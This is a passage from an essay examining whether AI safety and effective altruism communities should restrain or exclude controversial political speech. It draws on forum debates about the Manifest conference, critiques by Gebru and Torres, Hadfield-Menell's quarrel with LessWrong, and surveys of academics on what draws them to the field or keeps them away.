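Tolerance also affects who joins. Lukas Gloor, who took part in Young's debate, objected that putting truth-seeking above everything else was "driving out many people who are considerate". He denied that considerate people were worse at handling uncomfortable ideas, and questioned whether a community that loses them is seeking truth as well as it can.

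The clearest case appears in the comments on Austin's *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), a defence of the conference by one of its organisers. Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, wrote that a forecasting conference should suit him perfectly but that he stayed away because of guests with "edgy" opinions. Isa, a black attendee, nearly stayed away because of Richard Hanania, but found many of the controversial people very kind to her and said she generally preferred places where such conversations were possible. She also walked past someone asking Hanania why black people did so badly in so many fields, and she thought many reasonable people would tolerate less than she did.

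Austin had invited about 40 of the 60 or so special guests, and before the event he worried that too many provocative people would convince reasonable ones not to come. He looked for guests who were "warm, kind and gracious" to balance them, and later thought he could have gone further. The writer TracingWoodgrains, who defended Hanania's invitation, was more willing to lose such guests, and preferred that Wildeford stay home rather than come on the condition that Hanania be excluded.

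Both selection effects are therefore plausible, and the forum's readers didn't settle which was larger. A user called huw wrote that even associating with scientific racists turns away bright, kind and ambitious people, and 41 readers agreed while 16 disagreed. Ngo's comment in favour of truth-seeking did almost as well, with 42 votes for and 22 against. The voters had already joined the forum, so their votes don't measure how many people either effect kept away.

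The cases also involve a conference, where a guest bothered by someone's opinions can meet that person and may find them kind, but a professor who finds the same opinions on X does not have that chance.

### Political thinking as a skill

*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) gives a more practical reason for talking about politics. The text is a talk Richard Ngo gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston before the 2024 American election. It divides the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves: working out the ideas, founding organisations to act on them, and now influencing governments and public opinion. Ngo argues that this shift has made mistakes more dangerous, because a movement that gets regulation wrong can harm the whole world, whereas a failed start-up goes bankrupt.

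He draws his warning from the environmental movement, which he blames for climate change because it blocked nuclear power. He invited listeners to discount such claims by about a fifth. He fears that AI safety could do comparable damage, for example by centralising control over AI so thoroughly that a takeover becomes easier. He says that to avoid this, the field needs people who understand the large forces that shape politics over decades.

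Ngo offers an example of such thinking. In his account, technology gives talented individuals ever more power, while bureaucracy keeps growing. People who fear powerful individuals see AI risk as a kind of anarchy in which anyone might build a biological weapon, and want central control. People who fear growing bureaucracy worry that a few officials or companies will control everyone else through AI, and want power spread out. He associates the first group with Democrats and the second with Republicans, and asks how the field can keep the two from becoming enemies. The AI researcher Stephen Casper also thinks the field is too narrow. He describes AI safety as a never-ending institutional challenge, and opens with Plutarch's remark that politics is "a way of life", not a chore to finish.

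Much of Ngo's talk is about AI policy, which advocates of restraint already want people to discuss. But he also draws on Brexit, housing and European economic growth, which would be off topic on a strict reading. A taboo as broad as the one LessWrong users enforced around 2012 would have made the talk hard to publish there, though a norm about personal posts on X wouldn't have applied to it.

Ngo gained from publishing on the forums because readers tested his claims. He had blamed regulation for Europe's slower growth. One reader pointed out that between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew by 55% and the European Union's by 35%, while their populations grew by about 20% and 5%. With Europe's population growth, the American economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 ÷ 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), almost the same as Europe's. Other readers then cited sources that did find a gap in productivity,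 and the first reader revised his comment. By the end, the readers knew more than Ngo or his first critic had at the start. After an exchange with Habryka, Ngo also conceded that he should have distinguished more carefully between Elon Musk's stated support for decentralisation and Musk's real motives.

The talk also led at least one reader to blame the whole community for what one speaker said. A LessWrong user called Isopropylpod read it as right-wing propaganda and asked, "What happened to rationality? How did it get co-opted by the wealthy right". During the talk, Ngo had also mentioned that he'd just posted a Twitter thread about why a Republican victory would probably be better, and that it might be going viral. His argument for political thinking didn't require the thread. Members could have argued about the election on a forum, where people who disagreed had room to check his claims.

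### Staying out of power struggles

In his comment about Manifest, Ngo also says he expects the struggle for power over AI to become so complicated that effective altruists won't have the skill to win it. He concludes that their comparative advantage will be in seeking the truth.

A reader objected that comparative advantage only makes sense between parties who trade. A country that loses a war doesn't move its defence budget to its universities, even if its scholars are better than its soldiers. The reader added that if a community announced an unwelcome truth, everyone might shun it, leaving it no way to use its other ideas. The reader still thought the best amount of truth-seeking was probably a little higher than the current one.

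Ngo replied that a few outstanding contributions account for most of anyone's impact, so groups should build on what they are already unusually good at. But he didn't want the movement to seek out the most controversial subjects for public debate, and he expected its influence to come from ideas that weren't especially controversial. He thought openness would help the movement find those ideas by keeping the unusual people who think of them.

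Ngo warned in a separate essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, that attempts to control others usually backfire. He thought the field could be patient, since more people would become worried and join as AI improved. One critic on LessWrong wanted effective altruists to be ready to win a struggle over AI if human survival depended on it.

Even if Ngo is right, his argument gives little support to partisan posting. He defends the freedom to explore ideas and to invite people with strange ones. An endorsement on X is a very small move in a power struggle, and a movement that expects newcomers from every political camp has a reason not to annoy them before they join.

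### How much has to be public

Advocates of restraint can therefore accept most of these arguments and answer that researchers may still say what they like on forums and in private. A principle TracingWoodgrains recommended, "pluralist civility", seems to support them. It holds that each place should have its own rules, so that people can say in one what they can't say in another. Under it, X could have strict rules as long as other places didn't.

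But private places aren't entirely safe. Alexander imagines someone hacking a person's email ten years later, and Bostrom's message to a small mailing list became a scandal 26 years after he sent it. Forums are public, so a norm that began on X could spread to them for the same reasons. Young thought that once a community stops discussing a topic, reopening it is very hard. He felt that effective altruists still couldn't talk honestly about the Bostrom affair.

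Private conversation also doesn't reach people who haven't yet found the community. Ngo first heard of effective altruism through a LessWrong post in 2010 or 2011. Even Alexander's discreet scientists would occasionally let themselves be linked to a mildly heretical opinion, so that isolated doubters knew whom to approach. Reaching such people is the best reason in any of these texts for speaking in public. But the post Ngo read was about how to give to charity, and a professor curious about alignment can find its researchers through their papers.

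Young also worried that nobody could limit a ban to racism, though he wished someone could. Manifest's critics had first objected to guests such as Hanania, and some were already objecting to people whose offence, in Young's view, was an association with genetics. He asked whether the movement should ban that too.

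## The case for excluding certain views

People who want to exclude certain views object to what a speaker says and whom it harms, and would object even if no outsider noticed. They don't mind a member posting about housing policy, but they think a conference shouldn't host an advocate of racial hierarchy. Advocates of restraint worry instead about what outsiders will think of the field, so a racist who never embarrassed anyone in public would satisfy most of them.

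After Manifest 2024, one critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was more concerned about the harm than the bad publicity. The critic said that several people had witnessed or experienced racism at the conference, and that a movement devoted to helping others should hold its events to a much higher standard. The critic proposed a mild remedy, which was that the organisers could have left Richard Hanania off their list of special guests and still let him attend.

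### Who bears the cost

Supporters of exclusion argue that bigotry harms the people it targets far more than anyone else. One forum user illustrated this with a deliberately disgusting story in which activists for better sanitation soil their trousers every morning in protest and wear them all day. A sympathetic organiser invites many of them to a conference. Most people find the smell unpleasant, but the tenth of the population with a very sensitive sense of smell can't stay, so the organiser has in effect excluded them by refusing to exclude the activists. The user considered racists much worse than the activists, who at least had a good cause, and concluded that an event can welcome "racists or black people, but not both".

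People can keep an opinion to themselves, unlike a smell, which reaches everyone in the room. One reader of the story was willing to attend events with people whose beliefs were repugnant, as long as they behaved politely. But a black attendee who has read a guest's articles may be unable to forget them over lunch, and may wonder who else at the table agrees.

The same reader pointed out that effective altruism's own conferences also attract few African Americans, and doubted that speakers were the reason. The reader wanted to ask black people who had attended Manifest what they thought. Another user replied that those people had presumably known about the guests and come anyway, and suggested also asking black people of similar age and education who might enjoy forecasting but weren't part of the community. This user thought the result would be fairly trustworthy if both groups gave similar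 answers. The reader liked the idea, but nobody in the discussion offered to run the survey.

The evidence comes from the few people who spoke up. One speaker withdrew from the 2023 conference because the organisers had invited Hanania. A forum user wrote that someone at a party heard about their interest in animal welfare law and AI governance and guessed that they were an effective altruist. The user laughed awkwardly, half agreed and changed the subject. They blamed their shame largely on the movement's tolerance of race science. Someone interested in AI policy was therefore playing down their connection to one of the field's main sources of recruits. However, the user hadn't left the movement and was still trying to change it from inside.

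### Recruitment by extremists

Tolerated extremists may also recruit other members. Someone who drifted away from rationalist circles around 2020 reposted a comment from Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten, on how to win its readers over to white nationalism. The commenter, whose username was openly antisemitic, wrote that a direct appeal would fail because most readers judged politics by what was good for people in general. Claims about racial differences in intelligence and crime were better "entry points", the commenter argued, because a libertarian or liberal could accept them without giving up that outlook. The commenter expected some people to stop there and others to move on to loyalty to their own race.

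The former participant thought that many readers were too proud of "decoupling", their habit of judging a claim separately from the speaker's motives, to take the warning seriously. The comment is good evidence that at least one person had such a plan. It doesn't show how often the plan worked, and people who read these claims on the blog could also read the arguments against them there. Still, a rule against rudeness would not have stopped this recruiter, whose method depended on sounding reasonable.

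### What an invitation confers

When the speaker withdrew, Manifold (2023), the prediction-market company behind the conference, defended its invitation to Hanania. It described itself as a neutral provider of infrastructure that sometimes hosts content its staff strongly disagree with, and said a conference run on other principles wouldn't be a proper Manifold conference. It acknowledged that an event differs from a website because organisers must keep attendees physically safe.

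Anyone can open an account on a website, but organisers choose their special guests and list their names. Critics said that this choice gives guests status and reflects the organisers' values. One added that almost nobody would invite an open Nazi, so almost everyone already accepts that some beliefs can disqualify a guest and disagrees only about which. Austin wrote that Manifest's organisers had a short list of people they would not admit, but those people were on it for past misconduct in the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

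Organisers can invite a guest without agreeing with them. One forum user thought that many people who complain of "endorsement" mean only that the organisers consider the guest's ideas worth hearing. A defender of Manifest rejected even this and said a guest only has to interest enough attendees. To show consistency, the defender offered to invite Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism who, in the defender's opinion, often argues in bad faith. Another user, who did not want to campaign against Torres, still thought the invitation would be unwise because a place on the programme would reward bad faith.

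### Gebru and Torres

Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI and founded the research institute DAIR. She says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

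Gebru and Torres blame these movements for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace this ambition to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes are still widespread among people pursuing AGI, and accuse those people of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. In the abstract of their paper, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, they also argue that AGI is too undefined to be properly tested for safety, unlike a system built for a specific use.

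The link to eugenics is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to radically enhance themselves. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that early eugenicists tried to influence who had children, and that some developed the idea of creating a superior species. Genetic engineering later offered a way to alter individuals directly, and modern transhumanism grew out of both.

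The origin of an idea doesn't reveal much about the people who hold it now, so the charge of present-day bigotry needs separate evidence. Torres offers examples, such as leading longtermists who cite Charles Murray with approval. Torres admits to having been "a bit oblivious" to such attitudes during years in the community, but reports finding them everywhere after starting to look. A search for offensive statements can't show how common they are, but Torres's experience fits the argument that members who aren't the targets of bigotry may not notice it.

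Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, since it covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Torres replies in effect that both camps want the same future and disagree mainly about whether AI will kill everyone on the way. That disagreement matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety.

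Neither critic describes leaving or avoiding AI safety because of a colleague's remark about race. Torres gave three reasons for abandoning longtermism: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding its philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how earlier utopian movements had turned violent. Gebru disliked effective altruism when she first heard of it because its calculations seemed too remote from actual people. She could ignore it for years, but she told Truthdig that as its money spread through AI research, she came to feel that its supporters were "preventing me from doing my job".

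Timnit Gebru's Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) objects to the field's recruitment of academics. She describes grants for recruiting on university campuses, student groups that teach AI safety at places such as Stanford, and a NeurIPS workshop that advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. She calls effective altruism overwhelmingly white and male, but most of the essay is about funding and harmful products. She would still reject the community's research priorities if its events had no racist speakers.

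### Researchers who felt like outsiders

Three graduate students who found Gebru and Torres's paper useful have described their sense of not belonging. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) is about computational AI research in general, not AI safety in particular, and it doesn't examine what researchers post about politics. The students recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months about their experiences, looked for common themes in their notes, and wrote three accounts in a shared voice.

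The first account concerns an introductory data science course in which students had to remove unusual people from a set of medical records before training a model to predict insurance risk. The three belonged to groups that this step removed. The assignment included a discussion question about the people left out, but the automatic grading still required students to delete the records. The students assumed their discomfort came from inexperience.

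In graduate school, Raman and colleagues learned how armies and surveillance companies used computer vision. Senior researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology but warned that colleagues might dismiss them as "merely" the ethics person. They describe feeling at ease only in their third account, at a reading group on Gebru and Torres's paper in a community based at Stanford's education school. Walking back afterwards, the three of them discussed their alienation together for the first time. They attribute it partly to the pressure to work fast and to narrow ideas of who counts as a real AI researcher, which together made it easy to discount their objections and ignore the people their systems affected.

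Their story supports the claim that people can feel out of place for a long time without telling anyone. It offers less support for exclusion, because it doesn't describe anyone voicing bigoted opinions whom an organiser could have kept out. They complained in part that colleagues talked too little about the politics of their work, so a broad rule against discussing politics could have made them feel worse. They were still doing AI research when they wrote the paper, and they say it does not offer a general theory. They advise senior researchers to give a wider range of people a platform.

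### Bigotry and disputed science

Opponents of exclusion say that nobody can agree where bigotry begins. Two forum users disagreed about Hanania, although his writing is public. One, a regular reader, said that Hanania seldom wrote about minorities and that critics judged him by his worst remarks or by views he had renounced. The other cited his book *The Origins of Woke*, describing it as a long argument for abolishing civil rights laws.

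The hardest cases concern genes and intelligence. One user argued that the research relies on observational studies, which can't separate the effects of genes from those of culture. The user thought that society nevertheless treats any genetic explanation as disproved, and that people good at spotting weak arguments will notice. A large community of such people will therefore include some who have seriously considered racist beliefs. But by the same reasoning, nobody has good grounds to be sure that genes are responsible.

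The disagreement is also partly moral, and no study could settle that part. Even if genes explained some of a gap in test scores, that would not mean one race deserves more power or respect. An organiser could refuse to host advocates of racial hierarchy and leave the scientific question open. But the recruiter on Slate Star Codex recommended arguing about the science first and saving the politics for later, so a listener may struggle to tell a curious person from a recruiter.

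Another user feared that guests such as Hanania would make race science look more credible than it is, and cited statements against race science by American associations of geneticists and biological anthropologists. A defender of open discussion answered that the statements prove little if scientists risk punishment for disagreeing. This objection weakens the statements as evidence of what scientists privately believe, but readers can still check the research behind them.

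Another user disputed that uncertainty favours tolerance. If people couldn't tell a hateful idea from a merely unusual one, the user argued, it wouldn't be obvious that they should condemn almost nothing rather than everything controversial.

### Fears that exclusion will spread

Like Richard Ngo, one forum user expected taboos to expand, and said that banning three topics would be fine if members had to remove an old one whenever they added a new one. Another user had tried to keep Hanania from speaking at the 2023 conference but would still let people with repugnant views buy tickets.

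A forum user said that both sides fear a change that can't be undone. People who want exclusion fear that racist speakers will never leave once they arrive, while their opponents fear that a community that starts banning people will keep doing so. The user suggested acting now and reviewing the decision a year later, which would make either choice easier to reverse. A defender of Manifest preferred to ban topics at particular meetings, provided that the ban applied to both sides, and to remove only people who ignored it. This would keep arguments about race out of a forecasting session, but it wouldn't help an attendee who thinks a guest's writing elsewhere should disqualify him from being honoured.

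### Neurodivergent members

After the Bostrom email, Geoffrey Miller warned against punishing offensive remarks. He described effective altruism as a refuge for autistic people who are better at systems than at social cues, and he feared that critics would search for the worst thing such a person had ever said. He also pointed out that taboos differ between countries. When he taught courses for a university in mainland China, his students wanted to discuss racial differences in intelligence more than he was comfortable with.

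In one reply, a commenter distinguished accidental offence from deliberate provocation. The commenter wrote that members should forgive people who break a rule by mistake, but that the biggest taboos are usually obvious. Bostrom's own email showed that he knew about this taboo.

Autistic members also disagree with one another. An autistic man replied that open discussion of race and intelligence made him feel sick and anxious, and made him worry that he was associating with bad people. He agreed with Miller that autism probably makes it easier to consider a claim apart from its social meaning, but said effective altruism exists to do good and isn't a social club for autistic people. Another commenter felt that the movement was thanking its strangest thinkers for their early discoveries and then asking them to leave.

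In principle, the exclusion view should be easier on clumsy speakers than a rule designed to avoid scandal. Organisers would exclude a charming advocate of racial hierarchy but not a tactless person who believes in equality. In practice, they have to infer beliefs partly from wording, so people who phrase things badly are the most likely to be misjudged.

### The gifted researcher with abhorrent politics

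To test the exclusion view, a defender of Manifest imagined a brilliant alignment researcher who is openly a Nazi. The researcher took up the subject because he believes that Jewish scientists are driving AI forward and wants to stop them from killing everyone. He then makes a discovery that meaningfully reduces the risk of human extinction. The defender thought it obvious that organisations connected to effective altruism should give the researcher's work a platform.

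"Platform" could mean several things here, and using his results is the easiest to accept. Other researchers can check a proof and build on it without meeting him, and ignoring a correct one could lead to deaths. Researchers should be more careful with parts of his work that depend on his values, such as a choice about whose wishes an AI system should follow. Publishing the work would give him some credit, but supporters of exclusion can accept this because others would get most of the benefit.

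Employing him is harder to justify, because a colleague reviews other people's work, trains students and helps to choose new staff. Suppose he does as much as three ordinary researchers and takes a post that one of them would have filled. The laboratory gains the work of two people. It loses that gain if two colleagues leave, or if two good applicants stay away and nobody equally good replaces them. The laboratory would notice the resignations but might never learn about the applicants. It could reduce the damage by paying him to work alone, with no authority over anyone. One forum user who had strongly opposed Hanania's invitation didn't want universities to fire people for controversial right-wing opinions on factual questions, but thought nobody should hire an open neo-Nazi.

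Inviting him to speak adds the least to what anyone learns, since a co-author could present the discovery, and it gives him attention and status. One user replied to the defender that Jews and other minorities would withdraw from the event, as would researchers in fields already suspected of eugenics. The defender had meanwhile recognised that an invitation would raise the status of Nazis. A debate could be a partial exception, because attendees would hear him challenged. During the argument over Manifest, another user proposed "diplomatic immunity" for people who come to represent an opposing community, though with supporters of faster AI development in mind.

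The user who predicted the withdrawals also said that countries which wanted the work of former Nazi scientists generally used the research without making them special guests. However, the United States employed many of those scientists, and Wernher von Braun, a rocket engineer and former Nazi party member, directed a NASA centre and appeared on television to promote space travel.

The case also assumes that everyone knows how valuable the discovery is. The defender admitted that organisers can't be sure beforehand whether a discovery will matter. They usually have to choose between a speaker with abhorrent views and several others who might be just as useful, and then they lose very little by not inviting him.

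## What academics say draws them in or keeps them out

Supporters of all three views guess at how researchers outside the community react to it. Some researchers have described their reactions in public arguments, interviews and surveys. They complain mostly about how the community treats other people's research, and they rarely mention its members' politics. But almost nobody asked them about politics, and most of them already work in the field.

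### Hadfield-Menell's quarrel with LessWrong

The most detailed complaint comes from Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher at MIT. As a doctoral student at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, he worked with Russell on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a robot tries to achieve a person's goal without knowing what it is, so it has to learn the goal from her behaviour. Because the robot is unsure of the goal, it can have a reason to let her correct it or switch it off.

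About a decade later, Hadfield-Menell wrote on Twitter that LessWrong seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He argued about this for days, mostly with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site.

Hadfield-Menell first described an economist he wouldn't name, who had published a paper on alignment in the field's early days. Readers could take the paper to mean that alignment was easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky thought. When the economist posted about it on LessWrong, commenters kept telling him that his assumptions were false, although he had claimed only that his conclusion followed if they were true. He asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never considered alignment problems again.

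If the story is accurate, the field lost an academic because of how LessWrong's users treated him. Habryka asked for a link so that people could judge the story themselves. When he didn't get one, he guessed that it was largely misleading, because he thought LessWrong's users were unusually good at distinguishing "if X then Y" from "X is true". He later acknowledged that things probably hadn't gone perfectly.

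Hadfield-Menell then described his own experience with CIRL, which he had meant as a language for analysing alignment problems and had never called a solution. For ten years, he said, people from LessWrong came up to him at his lab, workshops and conferences to persuade him that it wasn't one. Their main objection was that an AI system which has learnt everything it can about a person's goal is no longer unsure of it, and so has no reason to defer to her. He understood the objection and agreed that CIRL didn't solve alignment, but few of them believed him. He said students and other academics grasped the idea easily.

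Habryka replied that LessWrong had not ignored CIRL. He counted more than 100 posts and 500 comments about it, and had spent over 50 hours on it himself. In his view, users were responding to Russell, the better-known co-author, who had promoted CIRL in books and talks as something close to a solution. Hadfield-Menell had never posted on LessWrong to correct this, and Habryka thought it would have gone well if he had. Hadfield-Menell said he had stayed away because he could see how the site received people like him.

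Lawrence Chan, who studied at the same centre and now works at METR, agreed with parts of both accounts. He thought the typical LessWrong commenter hadn't read the paper. But he also said that academic reviewers had misunderstood CIRL in the same way, and had harshly criticized a related paper because they mistook a framework for an algorithm. LessWrong's users do seem to have been unusually keen to argue about CIRL with its inventor in person.

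The two men also disagreed about how to evaluate research. Hadfield-Menell wanted critics to judge a paper by its claims, as reviewers do when they don't know who wrote it. Habryka said he would use everything he could find, including tweets, books and the authors' reputations, and that academics do the same. Neither of them connected this to political speech, but it applies there too. If academics judge work as Hadfield-Menell describes, a researcher's posts about immigration won't affect how they receive her papers, but if Habryka is right, the posts might. Hadfield-Menell was speaking of computer science, where he said the main venues hide authors' names from reviewers. Names aren't hidden from a professor who is deciding whether to enter a field.

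Hadfield-Menell avoided LessWrong but stayed in alignment research, and he recently ran an alignment track with anonymous review. His experience still affects how often he cites the site and whether he recommends it to his students, so one professor's bad impression can reach many people who have never visited it.

Nobody in the main threads, which run to about 27,000 words, complains about off-topic political speech, and nobody asked Hadfield-Menell about it. He did describe one penalty for association, which came from his own profession. He said machine-learning researchers engaged only superficially with his paper because it cited Nick Bostrom and took Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas seriously. This was years before Bostrom published his 1996 email, so the ideas must have been enough to put them off.

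### Other researchers who felt unwelcome

Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four in five trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have an experience like his. Nobody has checked the figure, but several people who joined the argument described their own experiences.

Jan Kulveit posted an essay arguing that different alignment problems interact strongly, so researchers can't solve them one at a time. Yudkowsky's reply began, "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit, who still posts on the site, thought that a newcomer who got such a reply to a first post might easily give up. Habryka agreed that the reply was obnoxious, but thought it addressed the essay's argument.

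Michael Cohen designed a theoretical AI agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. He said that nobody had been rude to him, but that LessWrong's users had shown no curiosity about the result. He suspected this was partly because accepting the result would have meant lowering their estimates of the danger. Habryka thought the paper was too dense for most readers.

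People who stay away from LessWrong seldom explain why, but Herbie Bradley did. He had read the site for more than ten years without taking part, because he thought its standards for publication and its founding assumptions about AI were wrong. His reasons didn't include politics. He had also stopped taking academic peer review very seriously, and thought that reasonable discussion of AI now took place in private chats and shared documents.

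Habryka conceded that LessWrong had failed newcomers at times, but argued that universities treat outsiders far worse. He said an outsider may spend months learning a discipline's conventions, wait six more for a journal's decision and then get a confusing rejection. Before 2022, he said, trying to publish on existential risk from AI in academia was "absolute hell". Esben Kran, who agreed with much of Hadfield-Menell's criticism, answered that machine-learning conferences give feedback within about a month. He added that many papers on existential risk had failed because they were weak or ignored decades of work in the relevant fields.

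Kulveit thought the criticism applied best to a group of followers who defer to LessWrong's old guard, and he doubted that it fitted the site's active users as a whole. Andrew Critch, who had spent years correcting misreadings of CIRL, said the site had improved considerably since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Professors who visit today might therefore have a better experience than Hadfield-Menell did, though his warnings might deter some from visiting at all.

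### Religion, rigour and free pizza

Academics who never tried to post on LessWrong also had doubts. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". If her comparison is right, academics distrusted the person making the argument before they had considered the argument, and more urgent appeals for help would have made them more suspicious.

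Krueger has also attributed the distrust to research standards. LessWrong users have a history of endorsing claims with little support, such as that future AI systems will be perfectly rational, or will base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems might do. He wrote on the forum that such claims lead some established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where a beginner knows very little and feels very sure.

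In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, were busy, and didn't want to write them. These are choices the community made, and they have a downside. Specialists in natural language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods.

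The article's only reference to politics is a brief mention of LessWrong's posts on "techno-eugenics". Neither Saphra nor Krueger brings up politics in their quoted remarks, and the article doesn't say whether the reporter asked them about it.

Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that language researchers took up interpretability because students wanted supervisors, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was "free pizza". These reasons could appeal to a professor who doesn't believe that AI might kill everyone or like the people who do. Krueger said that many researchers are drawn away from academia because they feel they can study the best models only by working for a company.

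Several readers told Transformer that the article was out of date or one-sided. One pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had organised a conference to bring in traditional academics, and had run a £15 million grant programme that could fund only half the projects it wanted to. The same reader said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference and that MATS sponsors NeurIPS. Another said that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now buys advertisements on LinkedIn to reach people outside the community. A third defended insularity as a drawback worth accepting to move fast, and called academia "captured and useless".

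Readers made these claims in replies that don't include evidence for them. If the claim about the grants is right, the institute had about twice as many attractive proposals as it could fund, so lack of money kept more of those applicants from starting than dislike of the community did. But academics put off by the community might never have applied.

### What colleagues will think

In 2022 LessWrong users discussed why serious conversations about advanced AI were spreading so slowly among machine-learning researchers. One user, who had worked in an AI lab at a large technology company, thought better arguments would make little difference. In this user's experience, most engineers and scientists prefer not to think about ethics at work, and do so only to the extent that their colleagues reward them for it or punish them for avoiding it.

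The user's example was an open letter then collecting signatures from well-known researchers. It condemned Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on over three million threads from an extremist message board and then let it post there more than 30,000 times without revealing that it was a bot. The user argued that the profession readily accepted responsibility for a harm its wider social circle already cared about. The user suggested that concern about alignment might spread the same way if people talked about it in the language of social harm, a style that LessWrong's readers don't much respect.

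A second user objected that this would turn AI safety into a culture war, and that culture-war issues seldom make progress in Congress. The first user replied that the aim was to change what researchers feel responsible for, not to pass laws, and the second withdrew the objection. The first then asked whether a good outcome would be more likely if the share of capable researchers who feel responsible for alignment tripled, but all the new ones cared more about protecting marginalised groups than about protecting open discussion.

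A third user predicted that diversity activism would absorb AI safety instead of supporting it. This user said it was already happening, and cited OpenAI's discussion of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, which dwelt on problems like the model's tendency to draw flight attendants as women. OpenAI's choice of which risks to discuss for one product doesn't show that concern about bias had displaced concern about extinction. The proposal also conflicts with the restraint view, since it would recruit researchers by making the field sound more left-wing, which could reduce support for the field among Republicans.

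The user with the industry background also gave the most direct description of political spillover in this testimony. The user wrote that colleagues found talk of catastrophic AI distracting, rude and low-status. They might take anyone who raised it for "one of those LessWrong people" and assume that person was "anti-woke" and thought Google shouldn't have fired James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo about why so few women worked there. Someone who expects that reaction will probably say nothing, so colleagues never hear the argument for alignment research.

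The remark is more telling because nobody had asked this user about politics, but the user admitted that the conversations weren't real. They were closer to what the user had seen online, and people at the company had been subtler. The setting was a corporate lab in or before 2022, and the user didn't attribute the stereotype to any particular post by a member.

Others in the discussion gave reasons unrelated to members' politics. One cited the "AI winters", periods when inflated promises led to a collapse in AI funding, after which talk of human-level machines seemed disreputable. Another, who had read most of the introductions to AI risk that people recommended there, said many were old, long or vague, and that newcomers could not easily tell which were worth the time.

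### Colleagues in AI ethics

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and other present harms of AI have many of the skills alignment research needs, but some want nothing to do with it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that these researchers and alignment researchers make about each other. It draws on published statements, not a survey, and presents the two groups as stereotypes that it then disputes.

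Politics comes up often in these complaints. Critics from AI ethics describe alignment researchers as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds who overlook harms to minorities. They also say alignment researchers have dismissed their concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues". Some, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, trace the field's ideas to eugenics. Alignment researchers complain that critics call them pseudo-religious instead of answering their arguments, and that they have faced social and professional punishment for raising concerns in good faith.

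Most of this is a dispute about which harms of AI deserve money and attention. It would not be settled if members stopped posting about immigration, though critics would have less to cite if members stopped posting about race and intelligence. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the dispute arises partly because alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI systems beyond human control, while their critics consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. If so, a critic who approved of every member's politics would still see little reason to switch fields.

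### Surveys and studies of people in the field

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examined why researchers in AI safety and AI ethics so rarely run experiments, interviews or surveys with human subjects. The study surveyed 93 researchers in these fields and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. About 71% of those surveyed worked in academia. Participants rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

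| Barrier to research with human subjects | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The list of barriers had no item about politics, so nobody could rate politics as a barrier. The ratings also concern one kind of research, and all 93 people had already joined the field. Still, the ratings suggest that busy academics may leave a project undone for ordinary practical reasons, and that time and money can matter more to them than a project's effect on their careers.

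The interviews contain better evidence about reputation. A woman in a theoretical research group told Bo and colleagues that she avoided studies with human subjects because her own colleagues might decide she was doing "'woman' research". A student whose supervisor cared only about test scores and building human-level AI planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research and slip in the questions that mattered to them. Guilt by association would have to work in a similar way, but in these cases the pressure came from people the researchers saw at work, not from strangers on X.

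One technical student suspected that people in AI safety were, in turn, prejudiced against traditional academia because they believed that little of the good research had come from it. Technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less often than the other respondents. This supports the complaint about insularity a little, although the survey doesn't compare them with technical researchers in other fields.

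Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues looked instead at how the community draws people in. They imagine an undergraduate who worries about the ethics of computer science. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job building language models, and only later realises how far one community has shaped her choices. Members' opinions on other subjects play no part in the story. But she is a hypothetical student who stayed, and they were studying how the community sustains itself, not why anyone avoids it.

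### Why the missing academics stay missing

None of this testimony or these studies isolates the effect of political speech, and even asking about it directly would have missed the people who matter most.

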